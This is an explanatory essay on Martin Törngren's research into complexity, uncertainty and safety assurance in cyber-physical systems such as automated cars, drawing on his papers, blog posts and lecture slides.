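# Martin Törngren on complexity and uncertainty in cyber-physical systems

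## Cyber-physical systems and Törngren's work on them

Martin Törngren is professor of embedded control systems (computers built into machines to control them) at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. He argues that the next generation of cyber-physical systems, which combine software, networks and physical machinery, will be more complex than present engineering methods and teams can handle. Uncertainty is part of that complexity, because engineers will have to release these systems without knowing every situation, fault or attack the systems might face.

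In *How to Deal with the Complexity of Future Cyber-Physical Systems?*, Törngren and Grogan (2018) are concerned more with future systems than present ones. They accept that current best practice can manage today's complexity, though it relies on rules of thumb and may not be cost-effective. But they find no comprehensive theory or method for integrating mechanical, electrical and software parts while accounting for safety, cost and availability. The US National Academies had reached a similar judgement in 2016, writing that the design of such systems was "often ad hoc". Gürdür and Törngren (2018) quote this in *Design Thinking and Systems Thinking for Cyber Physical Systems* and cite Törngren's own work alongside it.

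### What counts as a cyber-physical system

American researchers introduced the term cyber-physical system (CPS) in about 2006 for systems that integrate computation, networking and physical processes, such as pacemakers and national power grids. According to KTH's *CYPHERS* page, the term marked a need for new theories and engineering methods because engineered systems were growing more complex. Computers were already controlling machines directly by the 1970s at the latest, as Törngren points out in his article for the HiPEAC Vision (2021), a European survey of trends in computing. He sees the novelty in what becomes possible when engineers combine advances in sensors, batteries, materials, communications and machine learning.

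The "cyber" in "cyber-physical systems" (CPS) goes back to Norbert Wiener's cybernetics, the study of feedback, and to a Greek word for governance, though most people take it to refer to computers. Törngren accepts both readings. Participants at a HiPEAC summer school in July 2020 were given six interpretations of CPS to choose from, including "a clever term invented to gain more research funding", and their answers covered all six.

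In a 2018 blog post, *Definitions of CPS*, Törngren compares three formal definitions. Two American ones stress that engineers design the physical and computational parts together. The third, from the German academy acatech, emphasizes the computing side's ability to record data, use global networks, and offer interfaces to people. He adds that computer scientists dominate research labeled CPS, and that less of it deals with the physical side or with joint design. Most of his own work is in these less-studied areas.

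An earlier post on the same blog gives four cases for testing the definition, and they suggest that integration comes in degrees. A house with a computer in it does not qualify, because the two hardly interact beyond the power socket. A house with a meter that measures and reports electricity use shows some integration. A combustion engine with a computer control unit shows more, because designing the unit requires detailed knowledge of the engine. Törngren regards the fourth case, an industrial robot, as clearly the product of joint engineering.

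An electronically controlled car brake is an example of a cyber-physical system. When the driver presses the pedal, a sensor turns the pedal's travel into an electrical signal. A computer samples the signal many times a second, and its software calculates how hard each wheel should brake. The computer sends the result over the car's internal network to a unit at the wheel, where an actuator, such as an electric motor, presses the pads against the disc. The rest of the braking is physical. The pads grip the disc, the tyre grips the road, and the car slows by an amount that depends on its weight, the state of the tyres and how wet the road is. Other sensors measure wheel speed and send their readings to the computer, which adjusts the force. On ice, a wheel may stop turning while the car keeps sliding. The wheel-speed reading then drops suddenly, the software lowers the pressure, and the wheel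 begins to roll again.

Sensors and actuators connect computation to physical processes, and the timing of the two must match. A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 28 centimetres in ten milliseconds, so a message delayed that long by other network traffic changes the braking, even if the software contains no errors.

Törngren's lecture slides *Cyber-Physical Systems and Digitalization* (2026) show the same loop in general form, with a mechanical system, sensors, an embedded computer, an actuator and communication between them. The slides also contain two versions of a design structure matrix for a car. This is a square table with a system's parts on both axes and marks showing which part affects which. The brake's row has two marks in the purely mechanical car. Adding electronics and software raises this to eight, one for every other item in the table, because a programmer can then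 make the brake respond to the steering, the engine or the suspension.

Cars, traffic lights and traffic-management services that exchange data form a cyber-physical system of systems (CPSoS), a set of cyber-physical systems that work together although different organisations can build, own and run each one. City traffic is Törngren's usual example. Streets, vehicles and other infrastructure change at their own pace, and it is not always clear who is responsible for what. A carmaker has to integrate the brake, the network and the wheel units, but nobody has the corresponding job for a whole city's traffic.

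### The vocabulary of complexity

Törngren uses the word complexity in a sense close to unpredictability. In his paper with Grogan, which Törngren, Gürdür Broo and colleagues (2020) reprinted in the collection *Challenges and Directions Forward*, he defines complexity as the characteristic of a system that makes it difficult, and sometimes impossible, to predict accurately how the system will behave over time. The main difficulty is understanding all the relevant interactions, both among the system's parts and with its surroundings. Complexity in this sense depends partly on who is looking at the system, so an unchanged machine can become less complex when somebody works out how it behaves.

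Törngren borrows a distinction between objective and subjective complexity from the systems engineer Hillary Sillitto. Objective complexity consists of technical characteristics such as the number of parts, connections or paths through a program. Subjective complexity is the difficulty people have in understanding the system. Törngren and Grogan illustrate the difference with an imagined omniscient designer, who would still have to specify and connect every component. That remaining work measures the objective complexity. Subjective complexity comes from limits of knowledge, memory and communication, and it shrinks as engineers learn more or get better tools.

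Another pair of terms, essential and incidental complexity, comes from the computer scientist Fred Brooks, who called the second kind "accidental". Essential complexity belongs to the problem itself. A brake has to work on dry asphalt, wet leaves and ice, however it is designed. Incidental complexity comes from how the solution is designed, for example from the decision to keep an old component. This distinction does not exactly match the one between objective and subjective complexity, and Törngren and Grogan are not quite consistent about how the two relate. They describe subjective complexity as accidental effort, but a little later they allow that objective complexity can have accidental sources too. The later formulation seems better. An old control unit that a carmaker carries over into a new model adds parts and connections that anyone can count, so its complexity is objective, even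 though the braking problem did not require it.

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of the whole that comes from interactions among the parts and is not visible in any part alone. In the *Definitions of CPS* post, Törngren recounts that leading systems engineers had little consensus on what a "system" is but could agree on a few core traits, including emergent properties. Designers can create emergence on purpose. For example, vehicle stability control became possible when carmakers connected separate controllers over a shared network, and no single controller can provide it. Emergence can also be unplanned, as when automated cars enter a city's traffic and unexpectedly alter the flow, the amount of traffic or the number of accidents.

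A side effect is an unintended influence of one part on another or on the surroundings. Törngren and Grogan give the example of heat from friction, and note that physical side effects can be of the same order of magnitude as the intended behaviour. A friction brake turns nearly all the energy it takes out of a car's motion into heat in the discs and pads, and pads that get too hot grip less well. Software has side effects too. Two functions that share a processor can delay each other even though no designer meant to connect them.

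Composability is the degree to which engineers building a cyber-physical system can work out properties of the whole from the properties of its parts. Törngren and Grogan take their definition from the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, who calls an architecture composable with respect to a property if that property, once established for a subsystem, still holds after integration. Suppose a wheel unit responds within ten milliseconds on the test bench. If it still does so in the finished car, where every other unit sends messages over the same network, the architecture is composable with respect to that deadline.

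The other term is collaborating information processing systems (CIPS), Törngren and Sellgren's name for the teams of people and engineering software that develop a cyber-physical system. The term lets them treat the developers as a system too, with its own limits.

### The authors and the sequence of texts

Törngren came to these questions through his field, mechatronics, which combines mechanical engineering, electronics and computing. The earliest entry in KTH's *Publications by Martin Törngren* is a 1992 paper on real-time control, in which a correct answer has to arrive by a deadline. Papers on timing problems and on networks for distributed control followed in the 1990s, and in 2016 he co-wrote one on brake architecture for self-driving heavy vehicles. He had thus worked on delays, shared networks and awkward connections between software and machinery long before he wrote about complexity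 in general.

He has also stayed close to industry. According to his KTH profile, in 1996 he co-founded a company for embedded-control tools, in 2008 he started the Innovative Centre for Embedded Systems, a network of KTH and industrial firms, and he now directs TECoSA, a Swedish competence centre for trustworthy edge computing (computing done close to the machines that use it). These contacts give him a view of how companies develop products, but not a measurement of how well their methods work.

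Ulf Sellgren, Törngren's co-author on the 2018 chapter, earned his doctorate at KTH's Department of Machine Design in 1999. His thesis was on simulation-driven design, in which engineers use computer models to guide a design instead of only checking it at the end. He brought a mechanical designer's perspective to the chapter, which compares physical parts with software.

The line of texts begins with CyPhERS (Cyber-Physical European Roadmap and Strategy), an EU-funded project that ran from July 2013 to February 2015. According to Törngren (2015), in *A CPS agenda for Europe*, the project aimed to produce a strategic agenda with recommendations for action. It examined what Europe would have to research, teach and regulate to compete in this field. In *Cyber-Physical European Roadmap & Strategy*, Schätz, Törngren and colleagues sort the obstacles into scientific, technological, economic, educational,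 legal and societal ones, and add only the word "Complexity" to the heading for the technological challenges.

A later EU project, Platforms4CPS, had a more commercial brief. Its *Key Outcomes and Recommendations* lists business opportunities, a community roadmap and a technology radar among the project's tasks. Between July 2017 and April 2018 Törngren wrote eleven posts for the project's blog, most of them on basic questions such as how to recognise a CPS, whether CPS amount to a technical revolution, and what theory the field rests on. In the September post, *What are key overall challenges for development of future CPS?* (2017, also posted as martint), he predicted that future systems will be "of unprecedented complexity" and called for new theory, methods and tools. Two months later he asked what people mean by the complexity of a CPS and distinguished five facets of it. The 2018 posts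 deal mainly with safety and with DevOps, a way of working in which data from operation feeds a continuous cycle of software updates.

The November post also announced Törngren's chapter with Sellgren, *Complexity Challenges in Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, on the gap between the facets of complexity and the limits of the people, organisations and methods that have to deal with them. It appeared in 2018 in *Principles of Modeling*, a volume for the sixtieth birthday of the Berkeley computer scientist Edward Lee. Lee and Törngren had written together in 2013 on contracts between control and software engineers. In the chapter, Törngren and Sellgren ask which facets of complexity overtax the CIPS, and which differences between software and physical parts matter for design.

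Törngren spent two months in the spring of 2018 at Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey, where Paul Grogan worked, and their joint paper appeared that October in a special issue of the journal *Designs*. The paper addresses a broader question than the chapter does. Grogan led the sections on complexity in general, which cover its sources, its benefits and harms, and how it changes as technology matures. The omniscient designer comes from these sections. Törngren led the sections on CPS, the limits of existing methods and possible remedies, which include the judgement that present methods will not scale.

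In 2021 Törngren wrote for a broader audience in the HiPEAC Vision, a biennial document that the European Commission funds. According to TECoSA's *HiPEAC Vision 2021* (2021), his is the first of the invited articles. He asks how CPS will affect societies that depend on them for water, energy, transport and health care, and how engineers can design them around people and for a circular economy. In *Challenges when cyber systems meet humans*, a KTH news item on the article, Georgsson reduces this to the question of what happens when the systems fail. Törngren's article reuses the chapter's comparison of physical and software parts and adds a column for data-driven components, which rely on machine learning.

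Since 2018 most of Törngren's publications on CPS have dealt with narrower problems, many of them in the safety of automated driving. In the lecture slides of May 2026 he returns to the whole field and asks what companies and regulators need in order to manage the shift to products defined by software and AI. The chapter with Sellgren is one of three items on the slides' reading list, and another slide cites it under the title "The 'environment is the mould'". The image comes from Herbert Simon, who held that an artificial system is the way it is because its makers fitted it to its surroundings to serve their purposes. Törngren concludes that a machine for a more complex environment will need to be more complex itself.

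## How physical and computational parts interact to create complexity

### Five facets of complexity

In *Complexity facets of CPS*, posted under the username martint (2017), Törngren lists five facets of complexity that often come up in discussions of cyber-physical systems. He adds that most definitions cover only some of them. The examples below do not come from the post.

- Heterogeneity means that the requirements, technologies and parts differ in kind, so engineers describe one system in several notations, each with its own tools. A mechanical engineer describes a brake by its forces and temperatures, and a programmer describes it by its modes and the conditions for switching between them. A change to one description can make the other wrong.
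- Size and computability go together. Size is the number of connectors, states, requirements or lines of code. By computability Törngren means how fast the work of solving a design problem grows with the size of the problem. Deciding whether a set of programs will fit on a given set of processors is NP-complete, for example, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size.
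- Uncertainty and change cover conflicting requirements, untried technologies and doubtful sensor readings. A dark patch in a camera image of the road may be water, ice or fresh tar.
- Dynamics and structure make behaviour hard to predict, because it is non-linear, because parts depend on each other or run in parallel, or because something may fail. A tyre grips harder as the driver brakes harder, but only up to a point. Beyond that it grips less.
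- Goals and socio-technical context concern whether the goals are feasible, and the competition, conflicts and policies of the organisations involved. At a city junction, the bus company wants priority for buses and the traffic office wants to keep cars moving.

Törngren soon changed the list. Törngren and Sellgren's chapter has six facets, according to the summary in *Visual Analytics for Cyber-physical Systems Development* (Gürdür and Törngren, 2018). The first four are the same. Goals and social context are no longer a facet, although the chapter's idea of a "system" includes users, stakeholders, standards and laws. The two new facets are incidental versus essential complexity, and unintended behaviour. The lecture slides *Opportunities, risks and methodologies in a new era of autonomous and "smart" CPSoS* (Törngren, 2019) again list five facets, the fifth being incidental and essential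 complexity.

The additions do not fit easily with the other facets. The distinction between incidental and essential complexity concerns where complexity comes from, so it applies to all the other facets. Unintended behaviour is closer to a result of complexity than a kind of it. The list therefore works better as a checklist for engineers than as a classification that puts each problem in a single category.

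### How software differs from physical parts

Most of these facets would apply to any large system. Cyber-physical systems pose a further difficulty because their software and physical parts are complex for different reasons.

In his HiPEAC article, Törngren traces the complexity of software to connectivity and large state spaces. A state space is the set of all conditions a program can be in. Thirty on/off settings allow more than a billion combinations, and neighbouring combinations can behave differently. An engineer who has loaded a steel bracket with 100 and then 200 kilograms knows something about how it will carry 150, but a program that works for the inputs 100 and 200 can still fail at 150 if a programmer wrote a special rule for that value.

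Effects also spread differently through physical and computational parts. Heat from a brake disc takes time to reach other parts and weakens on the way, whereas a wrong value in a shared message can reach every unit on a car's network within milliseconds. Törngren and Grogan describe interactions in computer systems as both local and global, and much faster than physical ones. They trace many unintended effects to shared resources, programmers' assumptions about other components, and old, poorly documented components.

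For the physical side, Törngren draws on Daniel Whitney of MIT, who argued in 1996 that mechanical design cannot be like chip design. The argument grew out of a disagreement with a sponsor, the US defence research agency DARPA, which had urged Whitney's group to copy the methods of chip designers, who seemed to achieve far more with far fewer people. *Physical Limits to Modularity* (Whitney, 2002), an updated version of the argument, reports that about 300 people could bring a microprocessor with 3 million parts into production in three years, while a car with about 10,000 parts took 750 to 1,500 people around four years.

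Whitney's explanation is that machines carry significant power and chips do not. A chip processes signals, and only the logical meaning of a voltage matters. A circuit that represents one by 5 volts and zero by 0 volts reads anything up to half a volt as zero, so a small disturbance does no harm. A jet engine's rotor, by contrast, has to be balanced to within a hundredth of a per cent, or it will explode. A machine's most dangerous side effects, such as vibration, can carry as much power as its main function. Designers cannot remove them and often spend more time on them than on the function itself.

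Parts of a machine also push back on whatever drives them, which Whitney calls back-loading. Logic gates draw almost no power from each other, so a gate behaves the same however designers connect it. An engine behaves differently when it has a car to move, so engineers test it under load. A turbine and a propeller would be as independent of each other as two logic gates only if the turbine were the size of a house and the propeller the size of a small fan. Mechanical parts also usually have several jobs. The case of an automatic transmission, for example, carries loads, holds oil, dampens noise and keeps the gears in position. Mechanical designers have to check each part again in the complete machine, whereas chip designers can verify an element once, store it in a library and reuse it.

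Whitney compares machines with an ideal chip. He concedes in a footnote that too many hot components close together cause problems for the whole chip, so "practical VLSI will not be like ideal VLSI" (VLSI is the technology of putting very many circuits on one chip). His argument also explains why machines are hard to design, but it does not show that software makes them harder. Törngren and Grogan point out that physical limits such as inertia and energy, along with cost and safety, restrict what a machine's software may do and often force designers towards simpler programs than they would write for a general-purpose computer.

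Physical and computational parts also differ in how they treat time. In *Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lee (2006) writes that in the physical world time passes regardless and many things happen at once. Neither fact appears in the abstractions of computing, the simplified picture of the machine that a programming language gives a programmer. In a later set of slides, Lee adds that in all widely used languages, whether a program has run correctly does not depend on how long it took. By that standard, a brake program that calculates the right force half a second late has run correctly.

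Modern processors make it very hard for programmers to work out the timing for themselves. In *Absolutely Positively on Time*, Lee blames features such as layered memory and speculative execution, in which a processor starts work whose result it may not need. These features make processors faster on average but make their timing harder to predict. His article *Computing needs time* (2009) presents the passage of time as essential to making software and networks in cyber-physical systems repeatable and predictable. Törngren uses this argument in his 2019 slides and adds that multicore processors make the problem worse.

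The lack of a notion of time is a gap in common tools that engineers can narrow, not a fixed property of computers. Lee's slides show a Bosch Rexroth printing press whose network runs on ordinary Ethernet and still keeps delays within a reliable limit, and he reports that networks designed for such guarantees are spreading.

### From mechanical links to programmable ones

Electronics have largely replaced mechanical devices that only processed information, such as calculators. Whitney explains that this was possible because these devices used power only to represent information. Parts that must deliver power, such as engines and brakes, remain mechanical, and software now controls many of them.

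The design structure matrices in Törngren's 2026 slides show how electronics and software add connections within a car. Each matrix lists the driver and eight groups of parts: engine, clutch, transmission, differential, wheels, steering, brakes and suspension. Excluding the diagonal, where each item would meet itself, the nine-by-nine table has 72 cells. In the mechanical car, 20 cells are marked. If every mechanical contact counts once in each direction, that makes ten links, or about one per item. In the car with electronics and software, about 64 cells are marked, mostly for relations that engineers can program. The engine's row goes from one mark to eight. The wheels' row stays at four, only one of them programmable, presumably because a wheel has little in it to program.

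More generally, according to another slide, the number of connections grows roughly with N, the number of parts, where the laws of physics govern the connections, and roughly with N² where logic and information govern them. Mechanical parts have to touch or be close to affect each other strongly, and each has room for only a few neighbours, so doubling the number of parts roughly doubles the number of links. On a network, any unit can send a message to any other at any distance, so the number of possible pairs is N(N − 1)/2, which roughly quadruples when N doubles.

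For example, nine parts in a chain have 8 links, while nine parts on a network can form 36 pairs. With eighteen parts, the chain has 17 links and the network can form 153 pairs. The two matrices fit this pattern, but both describe a car with nine items, so they cannot show how fast the number of links grows as parts are added.

A programmable relation in the matrix is a link that engineers could create but may have no reason to. Törngren's 2019 slides include a production vehicle that the truck maker Scania built in 2013, with 1,500 logical nodes and 14,000 connections. Those nodes could form about 1.1 million pairs, so the vehicle used little more than one per cent of the possible links, or about nine connections per node.

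The nearly full matrix and the nearly empty network can both be accurate because they describe vehicles at different levels of detail. A single message from any function in the brakes to any function in the engine is enough to fill a cell in the nine-item table. N² is best read as an upper limit on the number of links, and the slides give no evidence that real vehicles approach it as they grow. Even so, the many possible links in a networked car make work for engineers, who have to check, for example, whether a fault in the radio can affect the brakes. In a purely mechanical car, they can rule out most influences by looking at where the parts are.

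Carmakers accept this because programmable links are useful. General Motors' 2002 Hy-Wire concept car, one of Törngren's examples, used a distributed control system instead of a mechanical steering column, which gave designers much more freedom in laying out the vehicle. Software determined properties that the column would otherwise have fixed.

### An unwanted feature interaction

A feature interaction occurs when two functions that each work on their own affect each other in the same system. In his November 2017 post, Törngren writes that unwanted feature interaction can result when designers leave some behaviour undefined, and he classes this as incidental complexity. He does not work through an example, so the one that follows is invented.

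A car has adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and a safe distance from the vehicle ahead by requesting more or less torque from the engine. It also has traction control, which cuts the torque when the driven wheels spin. A separate team develops each function, and nobody specifies how the cruise control should behave while traction control is limiting the engine.

A car on cruise control climbs an icy hill. The wheels spin, traction control cuts the torque, and the car falls below its set speed. The cruise control program adds up the speed error over time, a common method for removing small, persistent errors. Its torque request therefore keeps rising, even though traction control is limiting the engine. Near the top, the car reaches dry asphalt. Traction control stops limiting the engine, and the whole accumulated request takes effect at once. The car surges too close to the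 vehicle in front, and the cruise control brakes hard. The driver behind brakes too, then the next, and the braking spreads back through the traffic.

Both functions meet their specifications and would pass their own tests. The surge appears only in the complete car, and the wave only in traffic, so both are emergent. The two programs affect each other through the engine, the tyres and the road without exchanging messages, so a diagram of the software would show no connection between them. In the lecture *Constraints*, Whitney (2011) says that such undefined interactions can occur at undeclared interfaces, and lists this among the features of integral systems, in which modules share functions.

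The standard remedy in control engineering is to stop adding up the error while another function limits the engine. This is easy to do once someone has thought of the case, but the cruise control then needs a signal that shows when traction control is active, which adds a link between the two functions.

### Why a harder environment needs a more complex system

In his November 2017 post, Törngren says that the complexities of the environment, the system and the organisation that develops it are closely related, because "the essential complexity has to be matched". Herbert Simon described the environment as a mould, meaning that it shapes the system. For example, a car driven only on dry roads would hardly need traction control.

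A machine needs a separate response for each situation that requires one, and some way to tell the situations apart. An automated truck in a fenced factory hall can follow a line on the floor and stop when something blocks it. On a public street, the truck has to distinguish a cyclist from a parked bicycle and estimate whether a pedestrian is about to cross. Törngren and Grogan consider this ability to infer intentions essential for new systems that use AI. Inferring intentions requires more sensors, more software and more links between them.

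This sets a minimum for the system's complexity, but not a fixed ratio. Only differences that require different responses count. Anti-lock brakes can use much the same rule on ice and on wet leaves, because the software reacts to wheel speed and doesn't need to identify the surface. Engineers can also simplify the environment, for example by giving automated buses their own lane.

Complexity can also create more complexity. Törngren expects that developers will no longer be able to foresee every scenario, which makes safety harder to demonstrate, and that systems will have to manage risks while they operate. He warns that these protections may make the systems even more complex.

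### What engineers can measure, and what modules can do

Size is the easiest facet to measure, since engineers can count parts, connections and lines of code. They can also measure some of the structure, for instance by the share of marked cells in a design structure matrix, which rises from 28 to about 89 per cent in Törngren's car. Computability has an exact mathematical theory. The other facets are harder to measure. Engineers can count the notations in a project, but the count does not show how hard two of them are to reconcile. They can estimate how often a sensor misreads, but not how many situations they have failed to imagine. Non-linear behaviour has many measures but no common scale, and goals and social context are only a category, with no measure.

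Törngren and Grogan acknowledge most of this. They write that good metrics are very difficult to develop, that most existing ones cover only a few aspects of objective complexity, and that the few in practical use, such as lines of code, are very coarse. This weakens their prediction that future systems will increase objective complexity "by orders of magnitude", which could be true of lines of code or connections but has no clear meaning for complexity as a whole.

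Distinguishing facets of complexity can be useful even without quantifying them. Elks (2024), in *Complexity Awareness as a First Class Citizen in the Design of Safety Critical Systems*, argues that treating complexity as a single property does little to help create methods and tools to manage it. A faster computer may help with a large scheduling problem, but it will not help with a conflict between a bus company and a traffic office.

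Designers can restrain the growth of links towards N² by dividing a system into modules. If engineers divide nine parts into three modules of three and allow one link between each pair of modules, there are at most 12 links, 3 inside each module and 3 between modules, compared with 36 without modules. In software, they can enforce this limit with, for example, a gateway that blocks every message not on an approved list. Whitney gives a physical reason why this works. Information carries so little power that designers can stop it, but they cannot stop most side effects in a machine.

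Limiting the links between parts can rule out some of the most valuable functions, such as vehicle stability control, which depend on those links. Hardware trends can also make it harder to keep functions separate. Törngren's 2026 slides describe a shift in cars from many control units towards a few powerful computers, where functions that used to have their own processors must share one. Engineers can keep these functions apart with virtualisation, which makes one computer behave like several, but they must also design and check that separation.

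Designers have less choice with physical parts. A machine in which every part had only one job would be too big, too heavy or too wasteful of energy. Whitney predicts that machines carrying significant power will not become more modular, despite commercial pressure to make them so. A software boundary also cannot block a physical link. If the cruise control and the traction control ran on separate, unconnected computers, the car would still surge at the top of the hill.

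## Uncertainty, open environments and the assurance of safety

Engineers can easily prevent the surge on the icy hill once they have thought of it, but Törngren's argument about safety starts with situations that nobody has anticipated. On a city street, for example, an automated car may encounter a loose horse, a flooded underpass or a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

Safety engineers assess risk by listing hazardous events and estimating how likely and how harmful each one is. If an event is missing from the list, the total estimate is too low by an unknown amount. That is why Törngren, in his 2017 post as martint, expects a growing need for "dynamic risk management", in which the system estimates risk while it runs and acts on the estimate. For example, a car might slow down when low sun dazzles its camera.

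In *How to Deal with the Complexity of Future Cyber-Physical Systems?*, Törngren and Grogan write that absolute safety and security will not be possible, so systems will need ways to handle faults and security breaches during operation. They also rule out the traditional solution of shutting down when something goes wrong, because people will depend on these systems being available. The alternative is fault tolerance, which requires redundant parts, fall-back functions and adaptive software. Each of these adds components that can fail and connections that engineers have to check.

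Törngren offers no measure of this added complexity, and a simple guard can remove far more risk than it adds. The argument therefore implies a trade-off that engineers have to judge separately for each protection.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

One source of uncertainty is the world around the system, such as whether a pedestrian will step into the road. Another is perception, since sensor readings may not match what is there. Design assumptions are a third source, because engineers choose parts and connections before they know, for example, how a supplier's control unit will fail. Finally, the system and its surroundings change after release. Developers update the software, brakes wear, and electric scooters appear on streets where there were none during testing.

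These uncertainties need different remedies. A better camera helps with perception but doesn't reveal what a pedestrian intends to do, and testing before release doesn't cover a software update written two years later.

In *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), Khan, Beena and colleagues use an older distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which is natural variability, and epistemic uncertainty, which is lack of knowledge. Wind gusts are an example of aleatoric uncertainty. Engineers cannot predict each gust, but can measure how strong gusts usually are and design for them. Törngren's argument depends mainly on epistemic uncertainty, since people cannot measure the frequency of an event they have not identified.

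The survey, dated November 2026, covers 186 studies from 2015 to 2026 and sorts them into 16 overlapping categories. The largest, with 89 studies (47.8 per cent), is doubt about whether a system meets its safety goals and specifications. Another 53 studies (28.5 per cent) deal with uncertainty in the environment, and 28 of these also fall into the safety category. Khan and colleagues find that uncertainty arises during both development and operation, and that researchers' main remedies include runtime monitoring, adaptive control and probabilistic reasoning. These findings fit Törngren's view that open environments make assurance harder and that part of it must continue after release.

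Törngren treats uncertainty as one of five facets of complexity, while Khan and colleagues, in their survey, study it in its own right and include a good deal of ordinary sensor noise and random variation. Their largest category is defined by a consequence, doubt about safety, regardless of its cause.

The percentages measure what researchers write about, which may differ from what causes accidents. Khan and colleagues mostly included papers from a list of software-engineering and related venues, and their filter for venue and year removed 2,517 of the 2,726 records from their main database. A single author coded the papers for each question, although the whole team checked the categories. The venue list omits the journals and conferences where Törngren's group published the methods described below, so his own papers probably account for little of the agreement with him.

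### What happens to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems*, by Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren, adds "in a given environment" to the definition. Developers of an automated vehicle describe that environment in an operational design domain, which lists the roads, weather and speeds they designed the vehicle for. The argument then depends on claims that are hard to prove: that the developers have considered every relevant hazard, that the test conditions resemble later use, and that the vehicle will stay within its domain.

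Test driving alone can rarely supply enough evidence that a vehicle is safe. Suppose dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate of p per hour. The probability of driving T hours without one is then e^(−pT). To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below p, a developer needs enough failure-free hours to bring this probability down to 0.05, which is T = ln(20)/p, or about 3/p hours.

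For a failure rate p of one in ten million hours, the developer needs about 30 million hours without a failure. A thousand cars driving day and night would take nearly three and a half years. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7/p, or 47 million hours.

The calculation assumes that the system and its conditions stay the same. Hours accumulated before a software update are evidence about the old version. If the update only changes the colour of a menu, engineers can reasonably carry that evidence over. If it replaces the network that recognises pedestrians, they have to start counting again from zero unless they have other evidence that the new network is at least as reliable.

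A new operational design domain causes a similar problem. If one per cent of the 30 million hours were on snow, the developer has 300,000 hours of evidence there. With no failures, those hours support a failure rate below one in 100,000 hours, a hundred times weaker than the overall figure. That may be acceptable while snow is rare, but not if the company starts selling the car in northern Sweden.

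Developers can't solve this by freezing the software. Gyllenhammar and colleagues call frequent releases a "safety imperative" as well as a business opportunity, and an update may well remove a newly discovered hazard. Törngren's group has therefore worked on evidence and protection that do not depend on counting hours alone.

### Keeping track of design assumptions

ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of vehicle electronics, requires engineers to assign safety requirements to parts of a vehicle early, while they are still guessing about many of those parts. *ATRIUM* (2017), by Mohan, Roos, Törngren and others, some of whom worked at the truck maker Scania, proposes a process for recording these guesses.

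For every combination of a part and a way it can fail, the architects ask whether the vehicle could still do what safety requires. If it could not, they propose changes. Where they lack a fact, they write down an assumption and a question for an expert, then carry on. If the answer shows that the assumption was wrong, they use the records to find every analysis that relied on it. At the end, they add any unfinished investigations to a list of risks.

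One of their examples is a truck that drives itself on a motorway and is meant to give the driver ten seconds' warning before handing back control. A fuse blows and the forward camera stops working. To stay in its lane for those ten seconds, the truck could use a more accurate satellite receiver, follow roadside sound barriers with its side radars, keep behind another vehicle at all times, or carry detailed maps and a laser scanner. Some of these are expensive and others work only on certain roads or in certain traffic. At this stage nobody has tested any of them.

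At Scania, the team applied ATRIUM to a planned motorway function with about 25 parts and three types of failure, considering one failure at a time. They examined about 80 combinations, nine of which led to proposed design changes. They also collected about 40 questions, roughly 30 per cent of which showed that an assumption was wrong and required rework. Explaining things to a fairly new colleague brought out assumptions that the others had never stated.

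A control group of architects analysed the same function by the usual methods and reached comparable results, but with poorer documentation and traceability. The study gives good evidence that ATRIUM improves records but little that it makes the truck safer. Scania adopted the process for highly automated, safety-critical systems, although Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that they had tried it on only one function. Better records help engineers see which earlier conclusions no longer hold when a design changes, but they don't help with assumptions the engineers made without noticing.

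### A simpler channel that can take over

Some failures will occur no matter how carefully engineers record their assumptions. Adding a second copy of the driving software adds little assurance, because the copy is as hard to check as the original and may fail for the same reason. If engineers build two different versions instead, they have to decide what the car should do when the versions disagree.

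In *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018) propose a supervisor, a simpler second channel that checks the main channel driving the car. The supervisor has some sensors of its own, uses more predictable methods and always has an emergency manoeuvre ready. Its task is to bring the car to a state of minimal risk. Braking to a halt may not achieve that, since a car that stops in a tunnel or in the fast lane can cause a crash.

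The supervisor takes over if the main channel reports a critical error or if, for example, the car departs from its planned path. It also uses sensor data to estimate the risk of harm over the next few seconds, and intervenes if the estimate exceeds a set limit and the main channel does not start a safety manoeuvre. This dynamic risk management can flag a dangerous situation that no engineer listed in advance, provided the sensors detect it and the risk model covers it.

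The design deals best with hardware faults and design errors in the main channel, which remains responsible for reacting to other road users. Törngren and colleagues leave open how far the supervisor can help when perception works as designed but misses an object. More defensive sensing might catch some of these cases, but it could also make the car brake for objects that aren't there.

The proposal also illustrates Törngren's point about added complexity. The architecture has three control loops and nine labelled flows of data and commands, and the main channel has to monitor the supervisor in turn. The paper reports no experiment, so it does not show whether the supervisor would prevent more accidents than it causes. The group found it difficult even to formulate takeover conditions that cover all relevant hazards.

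### Driving within a risk limit

Much of the group's later work comes from Magnus Gyllenhammar, an engineer at the driving-software company Zenseact. Törngren supervised his doctoral thesis, which KTH announced in *Efficient Strategies for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* (2025). In 2025 the two of them and Gabriel Rodrigues de Campos, also of Zenseact, published *The Road to Safe Automated Driving Systems*, a review of methods that provide safety evidence. In *Collection of research gaps*, they explain that they assessed each method against eight challenges, noted where a challenge was fundamental, an obstacle or unclear, and derived a research gap from each such case.

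Their later paper on the safety argument draws on the review. Approaches that worked for earlier vehicles are no longer practical or efficient enough, and a full safety case will probably have to combine several methods, such as formal methods, which use mathematics to prove properties of a system. The car performs poorly if engineers assume the worst about everyone else on the road, but it may be unsafe if they assume that everyone follows the rules. The review's ratings are the reviewers' own judgements, so they are more useful for finding gaps than for ranking methods.

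Gyllenhammar's group favours precautionary safety, in which a car adjusts its driving to hazards it has not yet detected. Developers first set a quantitative risk norm, a table of limits on how often each type of loss, from a near-accident to a death, may occur. They then estimate how often each would occur under a given way of driving, and restrict the car's speed, distances and manoeuvres until the estimates fall within the norm.

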